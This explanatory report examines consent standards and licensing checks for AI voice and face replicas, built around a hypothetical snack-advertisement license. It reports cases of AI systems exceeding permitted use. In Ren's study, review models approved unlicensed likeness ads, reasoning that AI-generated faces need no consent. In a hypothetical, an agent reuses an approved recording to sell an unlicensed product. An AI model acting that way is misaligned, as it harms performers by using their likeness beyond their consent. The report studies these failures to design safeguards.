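On May 12, 2026, the actor Cate Blanchett and three co-founders launched the nonprofit RSL Media and a Human Consent Standard that anyone can use, famous or not. The organization has since changed its name, partly because "we are not a licensing organization," according to Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity*.

A person who uses the standard chooses one of three levels: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The terms can include payment, credit or a requirement to ask. The choices apply to four categories, which RSL Media (2026) described at the launch. "Work" includes songs, films and books. "Identity" includes a person's name, image, voice and movement. "Characters" covers protected fictional characters, including their voices, and "marks" covers logos, trademarks and some designs. A replica of James Earl Jones as Darth Vader would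 fall under both identity and characters, so a developer would need to check both his estate's declarations and Disney's.

Roth (2026) reports in *George Clooney, Tom Hanks, and Meryl Streep back new 'Human Consent Standard'* that an AI system can find a declaration through a website's robots.txt file, which tells automated visitors what they may collect, and then check it against the registry. The declaration applies to the person's identity "wherever it appears," not just on that website. If the terms require a license, the system may have to contact a separate license server, according to the draft wording quoted in RightsTech's *Putting the Brakes on Deepfakes*. This procedure suits a crawler that collects training data from websites. A generator that receives an uploaded photograph hasn't visited a website, so it would have to identify the person in the photograph and then query the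 registry directly.

The registry opened on June 23, 2026, for identity only, with the other three categories to follow. Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* (2026) reports that it accepts people in the United States and the European Union. Registrants enter their name, profession and a website or social media account, choose a level, and receive a Human Consent ID. The Next Web's *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool* (2026) reports that agents, guilds and managers can act for the people they represent through an approved pathway.

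Neither the launch announcements nor the foundation's website names an AI company whose systems check the registry. The supporters on the website are mostly actors, plus a director, a producer, a talent agency and a musicians' group. The closest thing to industry backing comes from the co-chief executive of Flawless, which makes AI tools for film. He praised the registry in the Nelson Meers Foundation's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett Launches Human Consent Registry to Protect Identity* but didn't say that Flawless uses it.

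The three levels are too coarse for the snack license. "Allowed" would permit every other advertiser to use the voice, and "prohibited" would contradict the permission the actor has sold. "Allowed with terms" is accurate, but a developer still has to look elsewhere for the terms on products, tone and dates.

### Really Simple Licensing

The Human Consent Standard builds on Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which lets website publishers state how AI systems may use their pages. *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (Boyer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines three types of permissions and prohibitions, based on the kind of use, the class of user, and the country. For example, a publisher could allow AI training by non-commercial users in the United States and forbid everything else. If a permission and a prohibition cover the same use and are equally specific, the prohibition takes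 precedence.

For the snack license, RSL could record "commercial" and the country codes for the United States and Canada. But it has no fields for product, tone or end date, and "commercial" describes a class of users, not one snack company. The actor could add a link to the full contract, but software would then have to interpret a legal document again.

RSL also lets a publisher require reports on how an AI system uses its content, and a system that can't supply them must treat the use as unlicensed. The same rule in a likeness license would suit performers well. A developer that kept no usage log, a record of each output made with a replica, would have no permission to generate anything.

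RSL also requires software to ignore any extension it doesn't recognize. RightsTech describes the Human Consent Standard as a module within RSL. If the module works as an extension, a crawler could comply with RSL 1.0 without ever reading anyone's likeness terms. Publishers' support for RSL is therefore weak evidence that AI systems will follow declarations about faces and voices.

### The Open Digital Rights Language

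The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) can express much more. The World Wide Web Consortium adopted it in 2018 as a general way to write usage terms as data. An ODRL policy contains rules about an asset, which here would be the replica. A permission allows an action, a prohibition forbids one, and a duty requires one, such as paying a fee or deleting a file. A constraint limits a rule by comparing two values, as in "the date is earlier than January 1, 2027."

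ODRL's standard vocabulary includes constraints on date, place, language, purpose and product category. It has none for tone, but a group of users can add one by publishing a profile, which is an agreed list of extra terms. A policy can also name who grants permission and who receives it, so it can apply to the snack company alone. If a permission and a prohibition conflict, ODRL by default makes the whole policy invalid. The actor would do better to choose the setting that lets prohibitions override permissions, because then one badly written rule wouldn't cancel all the others.

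### Encoding the snack license

The following rule set simplifies ODRL's notation:

```
FROM the actor   TO the snack company   FOR voice replica V-17

PERMIT generating speech, if
    date      is from 2026-01-01 to 2026-12-31
    product   is on the agreed chip list
    purpose   is an advertisement
    language  is English      (otherwise ask the actor)
    tone      is cheerful     (classifier, then a person if unclear)

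PERMIT publishing that speech, if
    date      is from 2026-01-01 to 2026-12-31
    country   is US or CA

FORBID both, if the subject is politics, alcohol or sexual content
FORBID passing this permission to anyone else
FORBID every use not permitted above
```

The dates translate exactly once the parties choose a time zone, since the year ends in Newfoundland when it is still 7:30 p.m. in Vancouver. Because there are two rules, the parties must also decide whether an advertisement generated on December 31 may run in January. Here it may not, but they could allow it by changing one date in the publishing rule.

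The territory limit can be encoded exactly too, because countries have standard two-letter codes. Puerto Rico has its own code, PR, which the parties should add if they mean to include Puerto Rico. The country condition belongs in the publishing rule because the license limits where the advertisement runs, not where someone generates it.

The term "potato-chip advertisements" needs a list of covered products that both the actor and the company accept. The company could supply the barcode numbers of its potato chips, which would leave out the lentil chips and the dip. Each new flavor would then need a new entry, and whoever can add entries controls the scope of the license. If the company could edit the list alone, it could add the dip, and the generator would start approving advertisements for it. The record should therefore refer to a numbered version of the list, and the actor should approve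 each new version, which takes a minute for one new flavor.

If a license allows only "cheerful" readings, that word can't be translated directly into a rule that a machine can check. It would be better to use a classifier to sort the easy cases and name a person to decide the rest, with a few recordings that the actor has approved as examples, than to define "cheerful" as a score above 0.8 from a particular classifier. That definition would be precise, but it would permit any reading that scores above 0.8, perhaps including a sarcastic one that the actor would hate. The subjects that the license excludes need similar treatment.

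The language condition isn't in the license. Without it, the software would approve the French advertisement for Quebec, because that request meets every other condition. In a rule set, unlike a contract, a missing condition means no limit. The final rule, which forbids everything else, doesn't help, because it applies only to uses that no permission covers. Before signing, someone should go through the likely requests and check that the software refers the doubtful ones to the actor.

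### Content credentials and other metadata

Photographers have long stored license terms inside image files. The PLUS Coalition maintains a common format for this, with a field for up to three licensees and others for start and end dates, regions, and limits on products or services. Software can easily apply the dates, but the product limits are free text, so someone still has to interpret them. RSL licenses can also go inside images, audio files and electronic books.

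Ordinary metadata is weak evidence of consent because anyone can edit it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a more secure format called content credentials, which are signed claims attached to a file about where it came from and how it was made. The signature covers both the claims and a fingerprint of the file, so software can detect a later change to either.

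A valid signature shows who made a claim, but not whether the claim is true. The snack company could sign a file that falsely states that the actor consented. A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, has therefore developed an identity assertion, which lets a named person or organization add their own signature to statements in the credential. Its standard roles include creator, editor and publisher. None of these fits the actor well, since the actor may have had no part in making the advertisement that uses their voice.

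The same group has a training and data mining assertion, which lets a rights holder mark uses such as training a generative model as allowed, not allowed or constrained, and explain any constraints in text. The actor could attach this assertion to the original recordings to limit training, but it wasn't designed to control which snacks a replica may advertise. C2PA also lets organizations define their own assertions, so a developer could put the consent record's identifier in every file the replica produces. Anyone who later questions the advertisement would then know which record to check.

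| Format | Product | Tone | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Consent Standard's three levels | Left to separate terms | Left to separate terms | Left to separate terms |
| RSL 1.0 | No field | No field | No end date for the license |
| PLUS metadata | Free text | Free text | Start and end dates |
| ODRL | A category, with an agreed list | Only with an added term | Exact dates for each act |
| Content credentials | Free text or a custom assertion | Free text or a custom assertion | Free text or a custom assertion |

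### Checking who gave consent

A detailed consent record is useless if a stranger created it. The best time to check identity is at enrollment, when a person first registers or a developer first builds their replica, because every later request relies on that check.

A common identity check asks the person to read a newly generated sentence aloud, then compares their voice with the recordings they supplied. This stops an impostor who has only old clips of the actor, but not one with a voice-copying tool, which can read the sentence in the actor's voice within seconds. Face checks that ask people to turn their head or blink have the same weakness, since software can animate a photograph. A live check is therefore most convincing when combined with something a replica can't supply, such as an identity document that a person inspects or confirmation from the actor's union. Many performers use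 a stage name, so someone also has to link the name on the document to the name in the credits.

A talent agent can pass an identity check and still have no authority over a performer's likeness. The record should state what the agent may approve, and the agent's access should end when the performer changes agencies. An agent with permission to accept chip advertisements shouldn't be able to switch the performer's registry entry to "allowed" for every use.

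Estates can't take a live test, so a registry would need proof of the death and documents showing who inherited the rights. Heirs can also disagree. California's law on dead performers lets heirs who together hold more than half of the rights exercise them for everyone, so two of three siblings with equal shares can license their mother's voice over the third's objection. A registry that blocked a use whenever any heir objected would give the third sibling a veto that the law doesn't provide.

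RSL includes optional fields for this kind of evidence. One is a true-or-false statement that the person making the declaration has the authority to make it. Another links to proof, such as an entry in an official rights registry. An impostor can simply set the first field to true, so a developer should look for the proof before building a replica.

A false permission can do more harm than a false prohibition. If someone falsely registers the actor as "prohibited," the snack company loses a few days while the actor corrects the entry. If someone falsely registers the actor as "allowed," other companies may publish advertisements before the actor hears about it. A registry could reasonably accept a prohibition after a light check and demand much stronger evidence for a permission. It should still check who submitted the prohibition, because a rival could time a false one for the week of a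 product launch.

### Lost, outdated and contradictory records

Many social media platforms remove metadata when they compress an upload, and a screen recording never copies it. A performer may therefore have set limits even if the file has no metadata. A generator that receives a voice clip with no record attached should ask the customer for one. Similarly, under RSL, software that can't obtain a valid license document for covered material must treat that material as unlicensed.

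Outdated copies are harder to notice because they look valid. An RSL publisher can set how many days software may rely on a saved copy of the terms before checking for changes, and the default is 30. If a developer saves the terms on April 30 and the publisher withdraws permission on May 1, the developer can keep using the old terms until May 30 without breaking the rules. RSL's shortest period is one day. That is probably acceptable for a crawler, but a generator can use a replica to produce thousands of advertisements in a day, so it should check the current record before each job. For the same reason, metadata should link to the record instead of containing a copy of the terms, because nobody can update that copy once the file is distributed.

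A single output may also need more than one person's permission. Venable's *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment* (2026) points out that the Human Consent Standard doesn't specify how its registry handles jointly owned works or characters that a studio owns. If two voice actors recorded a comic dialogue, one might choose "allowed" and the other "prohibited." The developer could use the willing actor's voice alone, but would need both actors' consent to recreate the dialogue. Software can make that distinction only if the record lists everyone whose consent the output requires.

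A registry entry can also contradict a signed contract. Suppose the snack actor gets tired of AI in May and changes their entry to "prohibited." Under a rule that prohibitions always win, the generator would stop working for the snack company, which has paid for the whole year. The rule would let the actor, or anyone who guessed the actor's password, withdraw consent even though the license gives no right to do so. But if the generator ignored the registry, it might miss the first sign that the contract was a forgery.

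A better rule is that the signed license governs the company it names, within its terms, and the registry governs everyone else. A new prohibition in the registry should still prompt the developer to ask both sides whether the license is in force. This is easier to settle if both have a copy of the record that neither can change alone. *MyTerms Contract Negotiation Protocol (MCNP)* (Curtis, 2026) proposes such an arrangement for privacy terms, in which the individual and the company agree on the terms and each keeps a record. A registry entry, by contrast, is only one side's statement, and the company may never have seen it.

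Registries may also contradict each other. In July 2026, Authentic Interactions (2026) announced a competing open standard for likenesses, the Digital Likeness Directive. HAND, which RightsTech describes as a registry for people who want to license their likeness, has issued identifiers since 2024. An actor who changed their mind would have to update each registry. If they forgot one, a developer would have to decide which registry to trust.

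### Control without a lawyer

Nikki Hexum, who runs the Human Consent Foundation, argues that control over AI uses shouldn't be reserved for people who can afford lawyers. Registration is free and takes a few minutes, whereas negotiating with every AI developer would be impossible even for a film star. The registry also lets honest developers check who doesn't want to be copied. This was hard before, especially for a small company with no practical way to write to everyone.

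Venable explains that the standard doesn't have the force of law and gives nobody a new right to sue, so a developer can decline to check for consent. That makes it hard to justify the claim by Kevin Huvane, co-chairman of Creative Artists Agency, that the standard gives artists "clear, enforceable control." Blanchett has conceded part of this, saying that "a registry will not solve all the problems overnight," according to Henning in *Cate Blanchett launches AI ‘consent’ tool in Parliament*. RSL Collective, the group behind RSL, doesn't claim to settle the law either, and its *Written evidence (AIC0023)* to the UK Parliament presents RSL as a way to carry out whatever rules regulators choose.

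Many US states protect a person's likeness, though federal intellectual property law does not. RightsTech therefore overstates the difference when it contrasts this lack of a federal right with the copyright that website publishers who use RSL can rely on. In a state that protects likenesses, a registry entry could help a performer show that a company could easily have learned of their refusal, and the proposed federal NO FAKES Act might give the entry more weight. But the performer would still have to find the misuse and bring a case, which usually takes a lawyer.

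The record of a signed license is much less open to the objection that voluntary signals bind nobody, because the snack company and the developer already have contracts that can require the developer to check the record before generating anything. A developer that skipped the check would then breach its contract with a customer or the actor, whatever the law says about registries. Consent records are therefore more dependable for performers who have already negotiated a license than for the people the registry is most meant to help.

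A registry could leave people without lawyers worse off. Venable warns that employers could make broad AI permissions a condition of work. If a small production company required every extra to register as "allowed," this would do more harm than an ordinary blanket clause, because it would make their faces available to every developer that checks the registry, not just to the company that wrote the clause.

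## Checking requests and refusing those outside the license

The developer has to compare each of the snack company's requests with the consent record, usually within seconds and without a lawyer's help. If the company is honest, nearly all of its requests will be permitted. The developer needs to block the few that aren't without delaying the others, and to respond sensibly to requests that nobody anticipated when writing the license.

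### Six steps

A generator could handle each request like this:

1. Decide whether the output would look or sound like a real person.
2. Identify the customer, and find the license that covers that customer and that person.
3. Test the request against each term, and mark the term as met, broken or unclear.
4. Refuse if any term is broken, hold the request if any is unclear, and otherwise generate the output.
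5. Test the finished output against the same terms before releasing it.
6. Record the request, the version of the license, the test results and the decision.

The first step takes no effort when the customer picks the snack actor's replica from a menu. It is harder when somebody uploads a picture. In *Consent as Continuing Governance*, Ren (2026) had five commercial AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, act as the review stage of an image platform. Ren submitted an AI-generated portrait of Ren's face, with no license on file and a note that an AI had made it. The systems approved the portrait for a skincare advertisement in 5 of 15 runs, and in 8 of 15 when the note also named the advertiser as owner of the image file. In all 13 approvals, the system's reasoning was that an AI-generated image doesn't show a real person, so nobody's permission was needed.

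That mistake would be fatal in a licensing business, since everything a replica produces is AI-generated. The system should check whether people would recognize someone in the output, however the customer made the picture. In two other runs, Gemini misidentified the person in the portrait as an unrelated public figure, so comparing an upload with the faces of enrolled performers also seems safer than asking a model who is in it.

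The system may also need to ask the user which license applies. An advertising agency might have two clients who have each licensed the same voice on different terms, and the agency's login doesn't show which client a script is for.

The output needs its own test because a model adds things nobody requested. If the snack company had licensed the actor's face and asked for a video of friends sharing chips at a barbecue, the model might well put beer bottles on the table. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes checks in much the same order, though they enforce general safety rules instead of licenses. A language model reviews the request. A second model examines the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the finished picture before the customer sees it.

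The record should also include refusals. If the company has tried eleven times to get a political advertisement, the actor may want to know before renewing the license. The record also lets the developer apply its first decision to a repeated request unless something has changed.

### Three scripts

Suppose in March 2026 the snack company submits three English scripts for cheerful radio advertisements and declares they will run in the United States in April.

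| Test | "Game night starts with a crunch" | "Vote no on the snack tax, then pass the chips" | "I've loved these chips since I was six" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, dates, declared country | Met | Met | Met |
| Potato-chip advertisement | Met | Unclear, since it also campaigns | Met |
| No politics, alcohol or sexual content | Met | Broken | Met |
| Matters the license doesn't address | None obvious | None that affect the result | A claim about the actor's childhood |
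| Decision | Generate | Refuse | Hold |

For the game-night script, the system generates the recording, confirms that the words match the script and the delivery sounds cheerful, and releases it.

The system should refuse the script because it tells people how to vote on a snack tax, and the license excludes politics. This applies even if the company argues that the tax is a business matter because it would raise the price of chips, or if the actor opposes the tax. The system should name the license term that the script broke so that the copywriter knows what to change.

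The childhood script meets every listed term, so a system that tested only those would approve it. Actors often say lines like this in advertisements, but they read the script first and can object. A listener who recognizes the voice may take the line as the actor's own testimonial, and it may be false. To catch such cases, the developer could also have a language model check whether each script contains anything the license doesn't mention that this performer would expect to be consulted about. This check will raise many false alarms.

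### Refusing, narrowing and asking

The system should refuse the snack-tax script because no further information could bring it within the license. Refusing the childhood script could reject a usable script, since the actor may really have loved the chips at six.

The generator could offer a narrower version, such as "People have loved these chips for years." That keeps most of the message and nobody has to wait. But the company should have to accept the change before the system generates anything. Otherwise the radio ad could make a claim that the company's lawyers never checked, and "for years" would be false if the brand launched last spring. The new wording also has to pass every test again.

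Asking the licensee works for facts the licensee knows, such as where the advertisement will run or whether the speaker is a fictional character. But the snack company doesn't know whether the actor ate its snacks as a child, and it would benefit from answering yes.

Only the actor can decide whether they consent. Asking them takes time, but less if the developer keeps the answers. If the actor replies "no claims about my own life," the parties can add that term to the record and apply it to every later script. The developer will have to ask again if the actor approves only the one sentence in question.

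AI systems differ in how often they ask for verification when consent is unclear. In Ren's experiment, asking was the best response when a request had no license on file or only the advertiser's word that the person had agreed. ChatGPT asked in 23 of 24 runs. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, asked in 5 and blocked the rest. Both responses protect the performer, but blocking gives an honest advertiser no way to get permission. A developer should therefore specify when the system must ask, and whom, instead of leaving the choice to the model.

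### When the license is silent

No license mentions everything. The snack license doesn't specify whether an advertisement may rhyme, last 60 seconds, or mention Halloween, and an actor who got an email about each of these would soon stop reading the emails. A generator that refused every unlisted feature would be useless, because every script has some. The license's reservation of all other uses doesn't help much, since the parties can still disagree about whether a rhyming potato-chip advertisement is another use or part of the licensed one.

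The main reason to hold a doubtful script is that wrongly releasing one does more harm than wrongly holding one. The company can usually run a harmless script a day late, but nobody can take back a script the actor would have refused once listeners have heard it. Suppose an unwanted testimonial would cost the actor $20,000 in lost work and a day's delay would cost the company $200. Holding the script costs $200 whatever the actor decides, while releasing it costs, on average, $20,000 multiplied by the probability that the actor would object. Holding is therefore cheaper whenever that probability is above 1%.

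The same calculation gives a different answer if the airtime starts in an hour and the company would lose $10,000 by missing it. Holding the script is then cheaper only if the actor is more than 50% likely to reject it, so the system would release a script that the actor had a 40% chance of rejecting. That seems wrong, partly because the company bears the cost of holding while the actor bears the cost of a wrongful release. The company also controls how urgent a request is, and could get more scripts through by submitting them late. A developer could prevent this by making the system ignore any urgency that the company created.

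When a license doesn't mention something in a script, a workable default would depend on the subject. Performers bargain over language, politics, sexual content, new media and new products in their contracts, so a license's silence on one of these is weak evidence that the actor didn't mind. They rarely bargain over other features of a script, such as rhyme. The system could hold scripts that raise one of the listed subjects and allow the rest, and the developer could add to the list whenever a performer objects to something new. This is close to Dougherty's view that consent covers what the evidence supports, with the union contracts as evidence of what performers in general care about. The default will sometimes fail an actor who has an unusual objection but didn't put it in the license.

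### Sora, ElevenLabs and Muse Image

OpenAI's Sora, an app for generating short videos, had the most detailed public controls for likenesses. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026) explains that users could record their face and voice as a "character," choose who could use it, and revoke access at any time. They could see and delete any video that included them, even other people's unpublished drafts. A stricter setting limited embarrassing situations and major changes to a person's appearance. 9to5Mac reported that soon after the app launched in 2025, OpenAI also let people write restrictions in ordinary language, such as "don't put me in videos that involve political commentary."

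Those written restrictions resemble the exclusions in the snack license. Sora's controls had no equivalent of the license's product list or end date, because OpenAI built them for friends making jokes, not advertisers.

They also depended on the app recognizing who was in a video. OpenAI's policy was to block public figures who hadn't opted in, but during the invitation-only launch users generated footage of the actor Bryan Cranston, who hadn't. OpenAI then agreed to work on its safeguards with SAG-AFTRA and the talent agencies, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Works With SAG-AFTRA, Agencies on Sora 2 Guardrails*. OpenAI avoided the problem in the version for outside developers by barring all real people and rejecting uploaded images with human faces, according to rules quoted in a post on its developer forum, *Sora 2 API*. This also meant that performers couldn't use that version to license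 their faces to a developer's customers.

In *Sora might have a 'pervert' problem on its hands*, Willison describes how the journalist Katie Notopoulos let anyone on Sora use her likeness, and a stranger made a video in which she appeared pregnant. She recognized it as fetish content when she saw that the stranger's whole profile consisted of similar videos of women. Willison doubts that any classifier could protect people from every such use. That is probably right for a classifier that examines one video at a time, since a pregnant woman is an ordinary thing to show. But Sora also stored the account's other videos, which Notopoulos had relied on. A generator that checks each request against the customer's earlier ones will catch some uses that look innocent alone.

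According to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, the Sora app closed on April 26, 2026, and developers' access was set to end on September 24.

ElevenLabs' Iconic Marketplace offers the voices of Michael Caine, Judy Garland and dozens of other people and characters, and requires approval before a customer can generate speech with them. According to ElevenLabs' *Text to Speech with famous voices, officially licensed*, the customer describes the project's format, purpose, audience and intended use, and the performer or rights holder decides whether to proceed. The two sides then sign a license that should define the territory and dates. Approval can take several weeks or longer.

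That wait is tolerable for a documentary with one narrator. Under this arrangement, people also decide the questions that software handles worst, such as whether a brand suits the performer. But the rights holder approves a project, which can contain many scripts. If the snack company used this marketplace, the actor could turn down the whole campaign, but if the actor agreed to it, the childhood line might still appear much later, in the ninth script.

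Meta took the opposite approach with Muse Image, which it launched on July 7, 2026. One feature let people generate images from the photos on public Instagram accounts unless the account's owner had opted out. Creative Artists Agency (CAA), which represents many film stars, objected the next day. It told Ray that nobody's likeness should be used without "clear, documented consent" (*CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*, 2026). It also asked Meta to protect likenesses by default and let people opt in, according to Tubefilter (2026). SAG-AFTRA advised all Instagram users to opt out. *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*, by Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, reports that Meta withdrew the feature on July 10, saying that it had "missed the mark."

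Meta had treated silence as permission, but silence was especially weak evidence of consent in this case. Most people had made their accounts public years before the feature existed, and someone who didn't know about a setting can't have accepted it by leaving it alone. An opt-in rule would have fixed this, but it wouldn't have limited what people did with a likeness after its owner opted in. CAA also wanted performers to be able to impose restrictions, monitor use and prevent false endorsements, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Those demands matter more to someone who sells licenses, and meeting them is much harder than changing a default.

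### The argument for checking at generation

The case for making the generator enforce a license has three premises:

1. The license binds the company that makes the request.
2. The generator is the cheapest place to prevent a breach.
3. The generator can tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

If all three are true, the generator should refuse whatever the license forbids.

The license binds the snack company, which signed it, unless a court would void the clause. But the developer may have signed nothing with the actor. If a lease forbids painting the walls, a tenant who paints them does wrong, but nobody expects the hardware store to check the lease before selling the paint. The developer is more involved than the store because its own system speaks the forbidden words. Still, the company's obligation gives the developer only a reason to help enforce the license, not a duty to do so.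 A contract in which the developer promises to check requests would create that duty.

The best evidence for the claim about cost is how hard it is to find violations afterward. During the dispute over Sora, SAG-AFTRA's Duncan Crabtree-Ireland said it wasn't feasible for rights holders to find every use of their material (MPR News, 2025). The snack actor would have to listen to the radio in every country where the license doesn't apply. An automated check before each recording is made surely takes less work.

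The generator is the easiest place to enforce some terms but not others. It can most easily enforce the ban on alcohol, because it has the script. The company can most easily keep the advertisement out of London, because its own staff book the airtime. But the company also profits if the advertisement runs there, so it has the least reason to prevent it. The generator can't stop a company from going to a developer with no checks, so it prevents honest mistakes much better than deliberate breaches.

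Ren's experiment supports the third premise when the record is clear. Ren gave the systems a one-sentence policy that using a real person's likeness requires a valid authorization covering the stated purpose. In the main test, they approved all 60 requests that had a valid license. They approved none in 540 runs without one, whether the person had refused, withdrawn consent, or licensed the picture for a conference program but not for a skincare advertisement. When Ren left out the policy and asked for an advertising brief, the systems wrote it in 12 of 75 runs without valid permission. Nine of the 12 briefs came from ChatGPT, which warned about the license each time but still wrote them.

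A developer therefore has to supply the rule with every request. But the test was easy because the license and the request described the purpose in the same words. The systems never had to decide whether a lentil chip is a potato chip or whether a testimonial needs separate consent. They reviewed still images of one person and did not generate any. Ren is also involved in a commercial project on authorized AI use of artists' likenesses, but states that the project didn't determine the study's outcomes or scoring rules.

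Even a system that judged scripts perfectly couldn't verify the territory term, because nobody has published the advertisement yet. When the system checks the script, it can only know where the company intends to publish, and the company may change its mind. The third premise is therefore false for this term and for any other that concerns what happens later, such as which pictures an editor adds.

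These terms need only the weaker assumption that the generator can refuse a request if the company's declared use falls outside the license. This catches honest mistakes but not false declarations.

The developer can sometimes avoid the problem by waiting to generate the speech until someone plays it. Some audio advertisements already adapt to each listener, so the system could estimate the listener's country when they press play and generate speech only for Canada and the United States. The company would never have a finished file to send to the wrong place, though a listener could still record the speech. For an ordinary radio spot, the developer could send the recording straight to the approved stations, which would prevent most accidents but would annoy an agency that wants to mix in its own music.

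### What a good check still gets wrong

Published error rates give only a rough idea of how often a generator will make mistakes on the license terms it can test, because none of them comes from testing a likeness license.

Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested 14 image generators in March 2026 with 1,809 prompts involving celebrities, fictional characters and logos. The three that the researchers ran on their own computers refused nothing. The 11 commercial ones refused from about 1% of the prompts, for Stability AI's models, to about 50%, for one of Amazon's. Celebrities had the second-lowest refusal rate of the five categories, but also produced by far the fewest recognizable images. In a set of 56 attempts to depict the actor Daniel Craig, the generators refused 7 and produced a recognizable likeness in 19.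 In the other 30, they apparently drew him poorly, which will offer no protection once the models improve.

To judge the results, Hoag and colleagues needed software that could spot a famous person, character or logo. The best of 14 candidates classified 67.7% of their test images correctly, while answering "no" every time would have scored about 54%. A developer that holds the snack actor's replica has an easier task, because it can compare an output with one known voice or face instead of with those of everyone famous.

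OpenAI's card for ChatGPT Images 2.5 reports that 1.64% of deliberately difficult prompts led to a forbidden image in a mixed category that includes fabricated depictions of real people. Most prompts in that category (74.5%) produced something harmless, so roughly 6% of the rest got past the checks. The card doesn't report how often the system refused harmless requests, which makes a low failure rate hard to interpret, because a system that refused every request would have a failure rate of zero.

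OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) reports that checks for sexual content involving someone's likeness stopped 98.4% of forbidden outputs and let 97.6% of acceptable ones through. For forbidden political persuasion, the figures were 95.52% and 98.67%. OpenAI adds that some misuse depends on context that its automatic checks don't have.

A check with low error rates can still make many mistakes. Suppose customers make 1,000,000 requests, 1% of which are outside their licenses. If the check catches 95% of those 10,000 requests and wrongly refuses 2% of the other 990,000, it misses 500 forbidden requests and refuses 19,800 legitimate ones. Only about a third of the 29,300 requests it refuses are actually outside the customer's license.

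The proportion depends heavily on how many requests are out of scope to begin with. The same check gives these results on 1,000,000 requests:

| Share out of scope | Caught | Missed | Wrongly stopped | Stops that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 5% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |
| 10% | 95,000 | 5,000 | 18,000 | 84% |

A careful company with trained staff would be in the top row. Nineteen out of twenty refusals it received would be mistakes, and its staff would soon learn to ignore the explanations. A check that works well for an open website with many pranksters may therefore be wrong for a licensee that rarely breaks the rules. If the check had Sora's rates for political persuasion and 1% of requests were out of scope, it would miss 448 requests and wrongly stop 13,167. The invented figures are therefore fairly close to what a real system achieved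 on its developer's own tests.

The developer could have a person review the stopped requests before refusing them. At two minutes each, 29,300 requests would take 977 hours, or about six months of one employee's time, which a business with a million orders can afford. But reviewers make mistakes too. If they clear 90% of the wrongly stopped requests and also release 5% of the forbidden ones, wrongful refusals fall by 17,820, from 19,800 to 1,980, while missed breaches nearly double, from 500 to 975. Whether that is a good trade depends on what the breaches are. An actor would probably accept it for a chip flavor missing from the product list, but not for sexual content, and the developer can set a different rule for each term of the license.

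An average error rate also doesn't show who the errors affect. If the snack company launches a root-beer-flavored chip, a crude check for alcohol could block every script for it while the overall rate of wrongful refusals stayed at 2%. To the company, the system would seem not to work at all. The actor can fix this in a minute by approving "root beer" as an exception, but only if somebody notices the pattern and asks.

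### Binker Cosen's critique

Binker Cosen expects automated safeguards to make both kinds of error, but her main objection is to the power platforms hold. Once a person hands over a voice or face, the platform decides what the safeguards forbid, how much access costs, how long it keeps the data, and whether anyone can challenge a refusal, and it can change its terms later. She cites Synthesia, where the topics an avatar may discuss, including legal advice, news and religious practices, depend partly on the customer's subscription plan. People who want to withdraw permission for training may also have to give up the replica. She calls even the right to revoke consent "a promise whose credibility depends on platform governance and transparency."

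For the snack license, the critique is that a check at generation replaces the actor's judgment with the developer's. The license forbids political uses, but the developer chooses the classifier, sets its threshold and decides what counts as political. If the developer loosens the threshold because customers complain, the system will allow uses it previously refused, even though the actor's license hasn't changed.

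The best reply is that she is writing about consumers, who accept whatever terms appear on the screen, while a performer with an agent can negotiate these points. The license can require the developer to get the actor's approval before loosening a check, to have a person review held scripts within a day, and to show the actor every refusal. The developer still runs the check but no longer sets the standard alone. The check's errors aren't a reason to do without it either, since the actors in the example above would face 10,000 breaches without the check and 500 with it.

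This works for performers who can get such terms. Someone with two days' work on a film will probably get the developer's standard settings, and Binker Cosen's account seems right for that person. She also points out that a trained replica usually can't be moved between platforms. When Sora closed, its users' characters stopped working, and so did the written restrictions that protected them. An actor who licenses a replica should keep a copy of the exclusions, the product list and the approved examples outside the developer's system, so that the next developer can start with them.

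## Agents that act under a license

Until now, someone at the snack company has written each script, sent it to the generator and decided what to do with the recording. The company could instead give the whole job to an agent, which might write the script, call the voice generator, mix in music, buy airtime and adjust the campaign based on sales figures. Each step uses a different tool, and no tool has information about the whole use.

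The advertising industry is already building connections between agents. A coalition of advertising and media companies launched the Ad Context Protocol (AdCP), as Cross-Kovoor reported in *Industry Coalition Ushers in Age of Agent-to-Agent Trading* (2025). AdCP is an open standard that lets agents find and buy advertising space and produce the advertisements. In the process that Magnite (2026) describes, a buyer's agent turns a brief into a structured request, and a seller's agent matches it with audiences and space. One analyst told Digiday there was a 70% chance that more than half the industry would adopt AdCP within two to three years.

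### The snack campaign, step by step

Suppose that in September 2026 a marketing manager tells an agent to spend $50,000 on radio advertisements for the chips in the United States and Canada. The agent reads the license, writes the line "Game night starts with a crunch" and gets a recording that passes all the generator's checks. The agent can still lose track of one of the license's limits at any step.

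| Step | What the tool has | How a limit can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Write the script | A brief and a summary of the license | The summary leaves out "no alcohol" |
| Generate the speech | The script and the declared use | The plan changes after the declaration |
| Edit the recording | Speech, music and sound effects | The agent adds the sound of a beer can opening |
| Buy airtime | The finished file, stations and dates | The booking runs into January |
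| Improve the campaign | Sales figures and a library of approved recordings | The agent reuses a recording for another product |

The last of these is the easiest to miss. In October the manager asks the agent to promote the company's onion dip cheaply. The agent picks the game-night recording, which sold more chips than any other and is listed in the library as approved. It adds "Now try our onion dip" in a stock voice and books the airtime. The ad now uses the actor's voice to sell dip, and the generator could not block this because the agent never called it.

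A test scenario published in AdCP (2026) shows how this could happen. A buyer cancels a booking, but the advertisements stay in the library with their review status intact, and the buyer can use them in a new booking. Keeping the status makes sense for most advertisements, since one that met a station's standards in September will probably meet them in October. But the actor's approval depended on the product, so it should lapse when the product changes.

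### Delegated authority and purpose limitation

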